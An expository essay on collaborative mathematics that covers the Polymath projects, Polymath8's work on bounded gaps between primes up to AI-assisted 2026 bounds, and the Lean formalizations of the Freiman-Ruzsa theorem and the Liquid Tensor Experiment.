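Tao credits Polymath5 with the first of his proof's three ingredients and the original form of the third. By this account, the group did much of the work. Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, describes a smaller contribution, writing that Tao used "some observations" from the project together with recent developments in number theory. The other participants' share is smaller still, because both Gowers and Quanta Magazine credit Tao with the Fourier reduction. Tao therefore supplied the most important step of the group phase, as well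 as the entropy argument and the final assembly.

Stroinski's comment is the best evidence for the other side, because a small team working in private would not have had a reader like him. Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle* describes him as a mathematics instructor in Reutlingen, Germany, with a doctorate from Tübingen. He had taken part in Polymath5, and he asked the question because he remembered its multiplicative subproblem. Tao had worked on the same subproblem and at first saw no useful connection. Tao might have found the connection later, since he was already looking for applications of the new methods, but his acknowledgement credits Stroinski with suggesting it.

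Tao credits the project with making the problem approachable. Using an image he attributes to Gowers, he told Quanta Magazine that the problem had been like a giant, perfectly smooth wrecking ball, and that after Polymath5 it "had handles". This seems fair, but solving the problem also required stronger methods, which came from two mathematicians collaborating in the ordinary way and from Tao's extension of their work.

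Tao was part of the Polymath5 group and could not solve the problem in 2010 or 2012, so his later success should not be treated as one person beating a crowd. He succeeded after Matomäki and Radziwiłł published a theorem that nobody in Polymath5 could have used. Granville told Quanta Magazine that everyone in the field had tried the problem and failed, so the group did no worse than the individuals before it. By the first of the tests set out earlier, it also did no better, despite attracting more discussion than the project that succeeded.

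### The record of sixteen projects

The Polymath wiki lists sixteen full projects and four short ones on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Six of the full projects broadly reached their aims, two produced partial results, and eight found little of what they set out to find. For projects 2 to 7 and 9, the table largely follows Kalai's verdicts in *Strength in numbers*.

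| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2009) | Elementary proof of density Hales-Jewett | Proof |
| 2 (2009) | Structure of "explicitly defined" Banach spaces | Hardly started |
| 3 (2010) | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Approaches, no proof |
| 4 (2009) | Finding large primes without using chance | Partial |
| 5 (2010) | Erdős discrepancy problem | Approaches, no proof |
| 6 (2011) | Better bounds in Roth's theorem | Hardly started |
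| 7 (2012) | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Partial |
| 8 (2013) | Smaller gaps between primes | Large improvement |
| 9 (2013) | A possible approach to P versus NP | Approach ruled out |
| 10 (2015) | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma | No solution |
| 11 (2016) | Union-closed sets conjecture | No proof |
| 12 (2017) | Rota's basis conjecture | No proof |
| 13 (2017) | Intransitive dice | One main aim achieved |
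| 14 (2017) | Homogeneous norms on groups | Solved in five days |
| 15 (2018) | Upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant | Improvement |
| 16 (2018) | Simpler proof that colouring the plane takes five colours | Improvement |

Tao explained the failures in *Strength in numbers*, a long version of a feature in *Nature* from February 2014. He said that projects that seemed to need "a genuinely new idea" had so far not been terribly successful. The participants would collect all the known techniques, work out why each one failed, add a few speculative suggestions and then get stuck. This describes Polymath5 well, and Tao found the new idea it needed himself nineteen months later. He thought the method worked better on problems that many people cared about and that could be divided into independent parts, many of which known techniques could deal with.

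He also said that a project needs an active leader to keep the discussion organized and moving, and that few people are willing or able to do this. By early 2014 he and Gowers had started all but two of the projects. Some of the failures may therefore have been due more to a shortage of organizers than to the mathematics. Polymath9, however, would probably have failed under any leader. Gowers was about to give up on it when Pavel Pudlák, a logician in Prague, sent him a proof of one of the three statements he had hoped to refute, which apparently ruled out the whole approach.

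Most of the later progress on the stalled problems came from individuals or small teams with a new method, which supports Tao's explanation.

Polymath11 worked on the union-closed sets conjecture, which concerns a collection of finite sets in which the union of any two sets is also in the collection. The conjecture states that some element belongs to at least half of the sets (leaving aside the collection that contains only the empty set). Gowers led the project for a year without finding a proof. In November 2022 Justin Gilmer, who had left academic mathematics and was working at Google, proved that some element belongs to at least 1 percent of the sets, the first such result for any fixed percentage. Gilmer, like Tao, used entropy. Picking a set from the collection with equal chances gives the highest entropy possible for a random choice from it. If every element were rare, the union of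 two sets picked this way would have higher entropy still, which is impossible because the union is also in the collection. Gilmer made the breakthrough alone, and within days other mathematicians had refined his argument to give about 38 percent.

The hot spots conjecture has a similar history. The conjecture is that as heat spreads through a flat metal plate with insulated edges and an uneven starting temperature, the hottest and coldest points typically move to the edge. It is false for some plates with holes, but Polymath7's participants tried to prove it for triangles whose angles are all less than 90 degrees, and got partial results. Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal then proved it for all triangles, in a paper published in 2020.

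Polymath12 took up Rota's basis conjecture, which concerns *n* bases of an *n*-dimensional space. If we write each basis as a row of an *n* × *n* grid, the conjecture is that we can reorder the vectors within the rows so that every column is also a basis. In 2020 Alexey Pokrovskiy proved an approximate version, which allows a small proportion of the vectors to be left out. Small teams also made major advances on the sunflower lemma in 2019 and on Roth's theorem in 2020 and 2023.

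Polymath4 is harder to classify. A computer can find a large prime quickly by testing random numbers, since about one in every 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime. The 63 participants wanted a method that was guaranteed to be fast without relying on luck. They did not find one, but they found an unusually fast way to tell whether the number of primes in a given range is odd or even. If it is odd, the range contains at least one prime, and one of its halves must also contain an odd number of them, so repeated halving leads to a prime. But they had no quick way to find a range with an odd count to start from.

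The successful projects mostly had more modest or more flexible goals. In Polymath14, Tao asked on his blog about ways of measuring the size of elements in a group, and the participants had a complete answer five days later. One of them, Siddhartha Gadgil, posted a computer-generated proof of a single inequality, which others studied and generalized. Polymath13 concerned dice that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Kalai (2017) announced in *Polymath 13* that the project had settled one of its major objectives.

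In projects 8, 15 and 16, any improvement on the best known result counted as progress. Polymath15 set out to lower the upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant, a number that is zero or less if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Its 57 participants lowered the bound from 0.5 to 0.22 by combining theoretical estimates with large computations. Brad Rodgers and Tao showed in 2018 that the constant is not negative, so the hypothesis is true only if the constant is zero.

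Polymath16 began with a discovery by one person, Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who did mathematics as a hobby. In April 2018 he proved that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. His proof used a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four. The project opened within days, and participants looked for smaller networks that also needed five colours. Anyone could try to beat the record, and a computer could check the result. By 2020 they had found a network of 509 points, but they did not prove that the plane needs a sixth colour.

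## Gaps between primes: a production line and a rival working alone

The eighth Polymath project started from a complete proof, which the stalled projects had lacked. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. Zhang noted that a smaller number was possible and left the search for it to others. The project's online group cut the number to 4,680 in about three months. Then James Maynard, a young mathematician who had stayed out of the project, lowered it to 600 with a simpler method.

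### How Zhang arrived at 70,000,000

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Among numbers with 30 million digits, the average gap between consecutive primes is close to 70,000,000, and it keeps growing after that. Zhang proved that there are nevertheless infinitely many pairs of primes at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed distance. The twin prime conjecture, which is still open, states that there are infinitely many pairs 2 apart, such as 11 and 13.

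Zhang looked for primes in a fixed pattern of numbers, called a tuple. The tuple (0, 2, 6) stands for *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6, which are all prime when *n* is 5, 11 or 17, for example. The tuple (0, 2, 4) gives three primes only once, at 3, 5 and 7, because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always divisible by 3.

A tuple is admissible if no prime blocks it in this way, which means that for every prime *p*, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by *p*. The tuple (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, which are all the possible ones. The tuple (0, 2, 6) is admissible. Its members leave 0, 2 and 0 on division by 3, so they miss 1. They also miss 1 on division by 2, and three numbers are too few to cover all the remainders for 5 or any larger prime.

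Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that the members of any admissible tuple are all prime for infinitely many *n*. Zhang needed only two of them to be prime. If some admissible tuple contains at least two primes for infinitely many *n*, then infinitely many pairs of primes are no further apart than the tuple's first and last members.

To prove that at least two members of the tuple are prime for some *n*, a sieve gives every *n* a non-negative weight, and we calculate the weighted average number of primes among the *k* members. If the average is more than 1, at least one *n* must give two or more primes. With equal weights, the average would fall towards zero as primes become rarer, so the weights have to favour values of *n* for which the members have few small factors. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had already designed weights of this kind in the GPY sieve.

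Calculating the average requires knowing how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders. When primes are divided by 10, for example, about a quarter leave each of the remainders 1, 3, 7 and 9. The Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem guarantees this sort of evenness, on average, for divisors up to about the square root of the primes in question, just short of what the GPY sieve needed. The Elliott-Halberstam conjecture would extend it to divisors almost as large as the primes themselves. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown that if this conjecture is true, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16. Without assuming any conjecture, Zhang proved a similar evenness result for divisors slightly beyond the square root that have only small prime factors, and this was enough to make the sieve work with *k* = 3,500,000.

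He then needed an admissible tuple of that size, and took *k* consecutive primes, all larger than *k*. No prime up to *k* divides any of them, so none leaves remainder 0 when divided by such a prime. For primes larger than *k*, the tuple has too few members to cover every remainder. With *k* = 3, this gives 5, 7 and 11, which is (0, 2, 6) shifted by 5. With *k* = 3,500,000, it gives a block less than 70,000,000 wide.

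### Five groups and one falling number

The first improvements left *k* alone and required only the first two pages of Zhang's paper. A week after its release, Mark Lewko pointed out in an offhand comment on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, that replacing one crude estimate would give 63,374,611. Tim Trudgian got below 60 million in a short preprint, and on 30 May Scott Morrison used a computer to find a narrower block of primes and reported 59,470,640 on a blog. Readers began to post further reductions underneath. They soon agreed to treat Morrison's post, retroactively, as the start of Polymath8, with the aims of understanding Zhang's argument and getting the smallest number out of it. These were the main falls that followed, including those after Maynard's discovery:

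| Bound | *k* | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 59,470,640 | 3,500,000 | A narrower tuple, found by computer |
| 48,112,378 | 2,947,442 | Better numerical values in the sieve |
| About 390,000 | 34,429 | The best weights for the GPY sieve |
| About 280,000 | 26,024 | Pintz's recalculation of Zhang's constants |
| 4,680 | 632 | Stronger estimates of how primes are distributed |
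| 600 | 105 | Maynard's sieve |
| 246 | 50 | Faster computation and an enlarged sieve |

The fall to 390,000 came from optimizing the function that controls how the weights fade out as divisors get larger. The participants solved this optimization problem with Bessel functions. Others then pointed out that Farkas, Pintz and Révész had already found the same answer, as had Brian Conrey in unpublished work.

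By the middle of June the participants had read all of Zhang's paper, and the work had settled into five parts. Zhang's distribution estimate rested on bounds for three kinds of sum, called Types I, II and III. One group worked on Types I and II, and another on Type III, which needed deeper results from algebraic geometry. A third group combined these bounds into a single estimate of how evenly primes are distributed. A fourth used the sieve to convert that estimate into a value of *k*, and a fifth looked for the narrowest admissible tuple with *k* members.

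In Polymath's retrospective, Tao, who led the project, compares this arrangement to a factory production line. Whenever somebody improved a Type I bound, the third group worked out a better distribution estimate, the sieve group used that to find a smaller *k*, and the tuple group then set a new record. The record fell daily for several weeks. By the end of June the participants had automated much of the process. A few lines of code turned a distribution estimate into *k*, and an online database supplied the narrowest known tuple for every *k* up to 5,000.

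The first Polymath project had mostly failed to achieve this division of labour. It was possible here because Zhang had already proved the theorem, and his proof consisted of parts linked by simple results. The sieve group could use a new distribution estimate without knowing how anyone had proved it. Gowers had asked for modules like these in his ground rules, but participants searching for an unknown proof could not tell in advance what the modules should be.

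Outside specialists also gave the project finished work. In early June Pintz released a preprint that optimized all of Zhang's numerical constants. Within a day or two the group went through it, corrected some arithmetic and lowered the record to about 280,000. Later, when *k* was down to around 6,000, the group ran into an error term that had been negligible for larger *k*. Pintz found a way to nearly eliminate it, which brought *k* down to about 5,000. Thomas Engelsma shared a database of narrow tuples he had computed more than a decade earlier.

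Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson contributed a simpler and stronger treatment of the Type III sums, based on work three of them had done a few months before. Michel thought that without an open project they would very probably "never have dared" to publish such a technical improvement and would have forgotten it. After their contribution, large gains could come only from the Type I sums. Several new ideas for handling those sums lowered *k* to 632 and the bound to 4,680, about a fifteen-thousandth of Zhang's.

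The participants then spent months writing up the proof in a shared folder, with different people working on different sections. They were surprised that it came to 163 pages, three times the length of Zhang's paper. Nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

### Maynard's sieve

The project's paper was in its last rounds of proofreading in late October when Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he quickly revised to 600. He had read several of the project's posts while studying Zhang's proof, but he meant to avoid competing with the group. While revisiting ideas from several months earlier about modifying the GPY sieve, he realized that he could now overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. His argument needed only the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem, which dates from the 1960s, and did not use Zhang's distribution estimates, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's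 paper and the project's.

*Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) describes the calculation that Maynard's sieve requires. We choose a function *F* of *k* variables, defined for non-negative values that add up to at most 1. Let *I* be the integral of *F*² over this region. To get *J*, we integrate *F* over one variable, square the result, and integrate that over the remaining variables. The ratio *kJ*/*I* measures how well the weights built from *F* pick out primes. If some *F* makes it greater than 4, every admissible tuple of *k* numbers has infinitely many shifts that contain at least two primes. The threshold is 4 because the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem controls the distribution of primes up to *x* in arithmetic progressions, on average, only for moduli up to about the square root of *x*. The Elliott-Halberstam conjecture, if true, would lower the threshold to 2.

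The GPY sieve corresponds to functions that depend only on the sum of the variables, because its weights look at the divisors of all *k* numbers multiplied together. If *s* is the sum and *F* = (1 − *s*)ˡ, the ratio works out as

2(2*l* + 1)*k* / ((*l* + 1)(*k* + 2*l* + 1)).

With *k* = 1,000, this is 2.99 for *l* = 1 and 3.74 for *l* = 10. Raising both *k* and *l* brings it as close to 4 as we like, but it never reaches 4, and no other function of the sum does either. Zhang's distribution estimates lowered the target to slightly below 4, which made the GPY sieve work, but only for a very large *k*.

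Maynard's weights depend on the divisors of each of the *k* numbers separately, so *F* can be any function of the variables. The best ratio grows without limit, roughly like the natural logarithm of *k*, and passes 4 when *k* is still quite small. As *k* increases, the ratio also passes 8, which guarantees three primes in a tuple, then 12, which guarantees four, and so on. Maynard could therefore prove that, for any chosen number of primes, there are infinitely many groups of that many primes within some fixed distance of each other, which nobody had managed with Zhang's method.

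Tao, the project's leader, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions at about the same time, though without Maynard's numerical results, and the two published separately. Maynard also had the benefit of the project's public explanations of Zhang's proof. This overlap makes it harder to treat the episode as a contest between a crowd and an individual. Maynard was also an exceptional individual, who won a Fields Medal in 2022.

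### From 600 to 246, and to 6 with a conjecture

Maynard joined the group for a second phase, Polymath8b. Combining his sieve with the distribution estimates from the first phase, Polymath8a, helped with groups of three or more primes but not with pairs. The estimates reach larger divisors than the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem does, but they cover only divisors made up of small primes. For pairs, the loss from this restriction outweighed the gain from the larger divisors.

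So the participants looked for better functions. Maynard had tested polynomials by computer, and the group cut the bound from 600 to 300 by rewriting his code to run faster and using more powerful machines. They then found what they called the epsilon trick, which lets *F* extend slightly beyond the usual region, so that the variables may add up to a little more than 1, but requires calculating *J* over a slightly smaller region. Without the trick, the best ratio the group found was 3.986 for *k* = 53 and 4.002 for *k* = 54, so 54 was the smallest *k* they could use. The trick brought *k* down to 50. The narrowest admissible tuple of 50 numbers is 246 wide, and the group stopped there because going further seemed to require enormous computation.

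The participants also asked how far the method could go if unproved conjectures about the distribution of primes were true. Assuming the Elliott-Halberstam conjecture, Maynard had reached a bound of 12 using a tuple of five numbers. To do better, the group had to get the ratio above 2 for four numbers, and they proved that this was impossible without changing the sieve. Successive changes raised the ratio to 1.845, 1.937 and 1.951. After several weeks, the epsilon trick raised it to 2.018, which gave a bound of 8 but required a stronger, generalized form of the conjecture. Further refinements got the ratio above 2 for three numbers. The narrowest admissible tuples of three numbers, (0, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 6), have a width of 6, so the bound fell to 6.

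No purely sieve-based argument can improve on 6, because sieves alone cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number. Proving the twin prime conjecture would take a method that overcomes this limitation, known as the parity problem.

### Taking part

Tao estimated that a dozen or two people actively participated in Polymath8, while many more followed it. Several of the active participants were not experts in this branch of number theory. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, found Zhang's techniques well outside his main field, but he noticed that the search for narrow tuples was a self-contained problem suited to algorithms he knew. Gergely Harcos, in Budapest, had recently learned that his grant applications would be rejected, and wanted a break from his main research. He checked the posts line by line and improved a few points in the arguments.

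Nearly all of them spent more time on the project than they had intended. Tao repeatedly tried to return to a long-term research project, but ten minutes' work on prime gaps might earn him a short-lived world record. He eventually shelved the other project, and the first phase of the prime gaps work alone took several months of his time. Sutherland gave up most of his summer. Michel checked for news and emailed an idea to other participants during a thesis defence. Maynard, too, was drawn in by the clear measure of progress and the constant supply of possible small gains, which he could work on in short bursts while travelling.

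The career rewards were less certain. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, joined expecting that the work might not count towards it. He supported the collective pseudonym but also considered himself a co-author of the second phase and wanted ownership of his part. Maynard, who had no permanent job, warned other junior mathematicians that hiring committees might find contributions like his hard to judge. He could accept this because the second phase was so closely associated with his own earlier work. Wouter Castryck, who worked on tuples, was a little uncomfortable co-authoring a paper when he had not grasped all its details. The participants planned to sign their retrospective with the pseudonym, but the journal asked for their real names.

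Mistakes were public too. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Nielsen's colleagues told him they were impressed by his bravery. Maynard thought it fortunate that he had not realized how many people were reading, because this made him more willing to post ideas he had not thought through. Some of these were useful, and he believed they helped more than polished versions would have a few days later. Gowers had predicted this in 2009.

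### What the group did better than an individual, and what it missed

Optimization suited the group best. More people brought more progress as long as they had different skills, since no one person was likely to combine Deligne's work in algebraic geometry, the GPY sieve and fast algorithms for finding tuples, or to improve all of them in the same month. Kowalski agreed with the mathematician Régis de la Bretèche that the project gathered what might otherwise have been many small papers, most of them slow to appear and some never written.

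Readers also noticed slips in Tao's posts almost immediately, and somebody usually knew the relevant literature. But checking the whole proof still depended on individuals willing to read all of it. Kowalski went through the draft line by line, recomputed every constant and found one minor mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought that a paper of this length, written in independent sections, could have had serious errors without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's". Each participant could get by with understanding only a part because Tao understood how the parts fitted together. He wrote most of the posts that explained Zhang's estimates to the others, and it is hard to see who could have replaced him.

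The project missed that it could do without the hardest section of the production line. Each group was improving its own part of Zhang's argument and was rewarded for it in the daily record. Maynard's idea would have made the distribution groups' work irrelevant to the bound. It fell within the sieve group's area, but that group had already found the best function of the kind it was considering. There is no sign that anyone discouraged a wider search, but the first phase had set out to optimize Zhang's argument, and changing the method was outside that aim. Maynard found what Bostrom would call a better representation of the problem, which is the kind of step Bostrom expects large groups to be poor at.

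The project did not frighten other mathematicians away from prime gaps, though some people had feared that its prominence would. Several mathematicians extended Zhang's theorem in other directions during the same months, and research on prime gaps sped up after Maynard's paper.

### The record in 2026

The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. At the end of August, Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240 by combining Zhang's kind of estimate with Maynard's sieve for pairs of primes, which Polymath8b could not do. Stadlmann kept the whole region that the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem allows and added an outer region for divisors with a large factor made up of small primes. This required more flexible versions of the distribution estimates from Polymath8a and from Stadlmann's own earlier work. The improvement, from 50 numbers to 49, was the smallest possible. Stadlmann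 presented it as a proof of concept, since the calculations took days and a larger computation would probably have given more.

AI systems went further within a week. *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, built on Stadlmann's paper to reach 212. According to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, the AI system AxiomProver wrote the accompanying formal proof in Lean, which assumes some of the analytic estimates. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* proved 186 and credits the proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who directed that work, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that an internal version of the model had reached 240 on 15 August, before Stadlmann's paper appeared, and soon afterwards 188, a figure that Anthropic also announced in early September. He said the last step, from 188 to 186, took the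 most work. Su called the result a real technical advance but not a major breakthrough, and expected others to beat it soon.

The best bound so far appears to be 182, from a tuple of 39 numbers. Sharifi obtained it by prompting GPT-6 Astra and reported it in *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182*, dated 4 September 2026.

These results change the verdict on Polymath8a. Stadlmann and OpenAI both used its distribution estimates, which Maynard's sieve seemed to have made unnecessary for pairs of primes in 2013. The group had published the estimates in full, including the parts that no longer affected the record, so they were available when someone found a way to use them in the new sieve.

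The group had also left room for improvement in numerical optimization, which was one of its strengths. Polymath8b had searched for *F* among complicated polynomials. Lewulis instead adapted a simple function from Maynard's original paper, a product of terms of the form 1/(1 + *at*), and multiplied it by a polynomial in the sum of the variables. For *k* = 54 this gives a ratio of 4.007, slightly better than the group's 4.002, and the advantage grows with *k*. Polymath8b had also proved that infinitely many triples of primes lie within a distance of 398,130. Lewulis reduced this to 31,140 with help from several language models, one of which suggested the transform that made the integrals manageable. Maynard's function had been in print for more than a decade, but no one, including the group, had tried it this way with much success.

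## Formalizing known proofs: Flyspeck, the Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Freiman-Ruzsa project

Like Polymath8, a formalization project starts from a complete proof, but a proof assistant checks the pieces. In the Freiman-Ruzsa project of November 2023, Tao and a group of volunteers formalized a 33-page proof in 22 days. Two earlier projects tackled harder material and took longer: the Liquid Tensor Experiment took nineteen months and Flyspeck took eleven years.

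### The polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem

Gowers, Tao, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had posted their proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture four days before the project began. Despite its name, the conjecture came from Katalin Marton.

The theorem concerns strings of 0s and 1s of equal length. We add them digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. Adding every pair of strings in a set *A* gives its sumset. A thousand long strings chosen at random have about 500,000 different sums, but the only sums of the four strings 0000, 0100, 1000 and 1100 are those same four strings. A set like this, which contains the sum of any two of its members, is called a subspace. Adding the same string, say 0001, to every member gives a shifted copy of the subspace.

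Roughly, a set *A* with few sums must be close to a subspace. If the sumset is at most *K* times as large as *A*, then *A* fits inside at most 2*K*¹² shifted copies of one subspace that is no larger than *A*. The project's GitHub page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, gives this version. An older theorem, which Tao (2024) quotes for comparison in *Marton's Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture*, allowed *K*² times 2 to the power (*K*⁴ + 1) copies. For *K* = 3, the new result lowers the limit on the number of copies from about 4 × 10²⁵ to about a million.

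The proof replaces sets with random variables and uses entropy to measure the distance between two variables. The distance is zero only if each variable is spread evenly over a shifted copy of the same subspace. The four mathematicians choose a pair of variables that minimizes a quantity called tau. If the distance between them were not zero, another pair would have a smaller tau, contradicting that choice. The last stage turns this result back into one about sets.

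### Cutting the proof into tasks

Tao invited volunteers to the project on 13 November in *Welcome!* (2023), posted on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. He was already confident that the proof was correct, and mainly wanted to learn how such a collaboration works. His co-authors had little interest in learning Lean, according to Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, set up a blueprint within 48 hours. Tao then filled it with lemmas whose proofs took about five lines each, where a normal paper might have used twenty.

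Each lemma first goes into the Lean files as a statement followed by "sorry", which makes Lean accept the statement without a proof. Other people can then use the lemma while a volunteer works on proving it. The theorem is proved once it no longer depends on any "sorry". Whenever someone submits a change, a server rebuilds the whole project to check that no other file has broken. Tao sometimes used his administrator privileges to skip this step, and broke the project several times.

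Tao assigned the work by hand. In *New version of "outstanding tasks"*, Tao (2023) posted 22 lemmas on 22 November, most with a note on how hard the lemma looked or which earlier results it needed. People claimed lemmas by replying, and they could hand back part of a task. Kyle Miller did this when a supposedly routine combination of inequalities turned out to need a separate identity, which Tao added to the list. Progress was so fast that Tao had to hurry to keep the blueprint and the list up to date, and he posted a new list about every two days. On 28 November he suggested a small extra task for anyone with nothing to do, and Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes.

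Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was preparing to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, suggested giving each lemma its own entry in an issue tracker, where people could claim it without going through Tao. The Equational Theories Project later automated the claiming of tasks.

### One lemma and three volunteers

The lemma "bounded entropy implies concentration" belongs to the last stage of the proof. It states that a random variable with entropy *H* takes at least one of its values with probability at least *e*⁻ᴴ. A fair die has entropy log 6, for example, so some face has probability at least 1/6. The short proof uses the definition of entropy as the average of −log *p* over the possible values, weighted by each value's probability *p*. An average cannot be smaller than every number in it, so some value has −log *p* at most *H*, and therefore *p* at least *e*⁻ᴴ.

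Jonas Bayer had claimed this lemma by 22 November. Four days later, it emerged that two other people had also been working on it (Tao, 2023, *Outstanding tasks, version 3.0*). One was a hobbyist with the username llllvvuu, who had seen the lemma on Twitter and tried it to learn Lean. The other was Paul Lezeau, a doctoral student in London, who had misread the list. Bayer had not finished, so he suggested using Lezeau's version.

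Lezeau submitted it with two minor steps still marked "sorry". Sixteen minutes later Tao pointed out that one of them was false. It stated that −log *x* is at most −*x* log *x* when *x* lies between 0 and 1, but at *x* = 1/2 the first is 0.69 and the second 0.35. Lezeau posted a repaired argument within an hour, then found that somebody had already proved one of the new steps it needed.

Lean would never have certified the theorem while it depended on that false step. But Lean accepts a placeholder for a proof whether the statement is true or false, so without Tao another volunteer might have spent hours trying to prove a false statement. Three people had also done overlapping work on a lemma that takes a few lines on paper, though the duplication wasted little effort because the tasks were so small.

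### Agreeing on what entropy is

Before anyone could prove such lemmas, the group had to decide how to define entropy, because Mathlib had no definition. Tao listed four levels of generality. The simplest, which covers variables with finitely many values on a finite probability space, was enough for this proof. Bhavik Mehta had already formalized some of this version for another project but had not offered it to Mathlib, since a shared library ought to have a general version. The simplest definition would be quicker to work with but less useful to later projects.

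The group also had to prove that results about entropy carried over to conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once we know another variable *Z*. For example, the entropy of two variables together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. On paper, the conditional version takes one line. We fix a value of *Z*, apply the inequality, and average over all values. In Lean, fixing a value of *Z* changes the underlying probabilities, and if that value has probability zero, the usual formula divides by zero.

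Tao had written his own definition of a probability space to deal with this. On 15 November Rémy Degenne, a specialist in Mathlib's probability theory, proposed an alternative that used only definitions already in the library (Degenne 2023, *mathlib-only approach to entropy*). He defined entropy for a measure, which is an assignment of weights to events. Conditional entropy then used the same definition with different measures, and in the impossible case the measure was zero everywhere. Tao asked whether the averaging argument would still work, and within an hour he was calling his own files obsolete.

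That night, Dillies reported having stated most of the basic lemmas and proved most of those (Dillies 2023, in *Entropy*). Four days later, Degenne generalized the definition again because this made another proof easier. Choosing the definition took about two days, but building up the theory took most of the first week. Degenne eventually wrote more than 5,000 lines of code, and he thought none of it had anything to do with the main part of the paper.

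Here the group was better than its leader. Tao knew the mathematics as well as anyone, but Degenne knew what Mathlib already contained and what would work well with it.

### Labour, refereeing and the Tao effect

The complete proof passed Lean's check on 5 December. Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, thanked nineteen people by name and estimated that he had written about 5 percent of the code. He had spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating the others. He found the interesting parts of the proof fairly easy to formalize, while "obvious" steps took longest. One such step was showing that if four variables are independent, the sum of two of them is independent of the sum of the other two.

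The volunteers did nearly all the coding, many of them without understanding the whole argument. Rob Lewis, who called himself a bystander, proved one of the lemmas on the list and later had to ask whether he could make a standard assumption about the variables in another. The volunteers could work this way only because someone who did understand the argument had written it out in unusual detail. In a post during the project, Tao (2023) called writing out the argument as important as the formalization itself, and thought that a larger project would need a significant group of people to do it.

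The project was less useful as refereeing, since it found only very minor typos in the paper. People still had to think about what the formal statements meant. Sébastien Gouëzel noticed that the final theorem also held for infinite groups, but for a trivial reason. The function that counted the shifted copies returns zero for an infinite set, so infinitely many copies could "cover" *A* and Lean would count them as zero.

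It is unclear how much of the speed was due to Tao's fame. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who had led an earlier project, replied to Tao that the project had attracted help because a famous team had just solved a central problem. Patrick Massot, who created the blueprint tool, wrote more bluntly in the same discussion that Peter Scholze or Terence Tao could launch a project and instantly get fifteen people, and that "it simply doesn't work otherwise". He cited two projects with less famous leaders that had succeeded much more slowly. Even this project did not come close to keeping up with research, since by his count at least 2,000 new mathematics papers had appeared during the same three weeks.

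Later events support Massot. Tao had guessed that each extension of the theorem would take days if people stayed as active. In November 2024, Tao (2024), in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*, restarted work on two extensions, one of which lowered the exponent in the bound from 11 to 9. Six months later, Tao (2025), in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0*, reported that this one was done, thanks to "heroic efforts" by Gouëzel, and that the other was about half finished. The leader and the blueprint method were the same as before and the library had grown, so the main thing missing was the excitement of a new breakthrough.

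### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Tao was sure that his theorem was true without checking it in Lean, but Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, was less sure of his. He and Dustin Clausen had developed condensed mathematics, a framework for doing algebra with objects that also have a notion of nearness, such as the real numbers. Their main theorem on "liquid vector spaces" states that a certain algebraic obstruction is always zero. The written proof is only about ten pages long but depends on a great deal of background.

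On 5 December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged the formalization community to check the proof. He wrote that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it, still had small doubts, and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Commelin had encouraged him to issue the challenge. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Commelin feared he might spend two years on the proof only for other mathematicians to shrug and say that Scholze had already proved it, so he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the work's importance.

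Commelin led the project. His slides, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin 2023), list eleven members of the Lean community and "many others". The contributors had no task list like Tao's, and the blueprint grew along with the code. Buzzard recalled in the Freiman-Ruzsa welcome thread that people mostly found work by picking a statement marked "sorry". Sometimes even the definitions were placeholders. Adam Topaz, another contributor, explained that the team could leave a definition blank, state a few lemmas about how the object should behave, and build on those while somebody else worked out the definition.

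The team reached its first milestone, the technical core of the proof, in about six months. According to Commelin (2022), they completed the project on 14 July 2022. They spent much of the last thirteen months on background theory. At the start, Lean had no definition of condensed sets, the basic objects of the framework, or of the Ext groups in which the obstruction lies.

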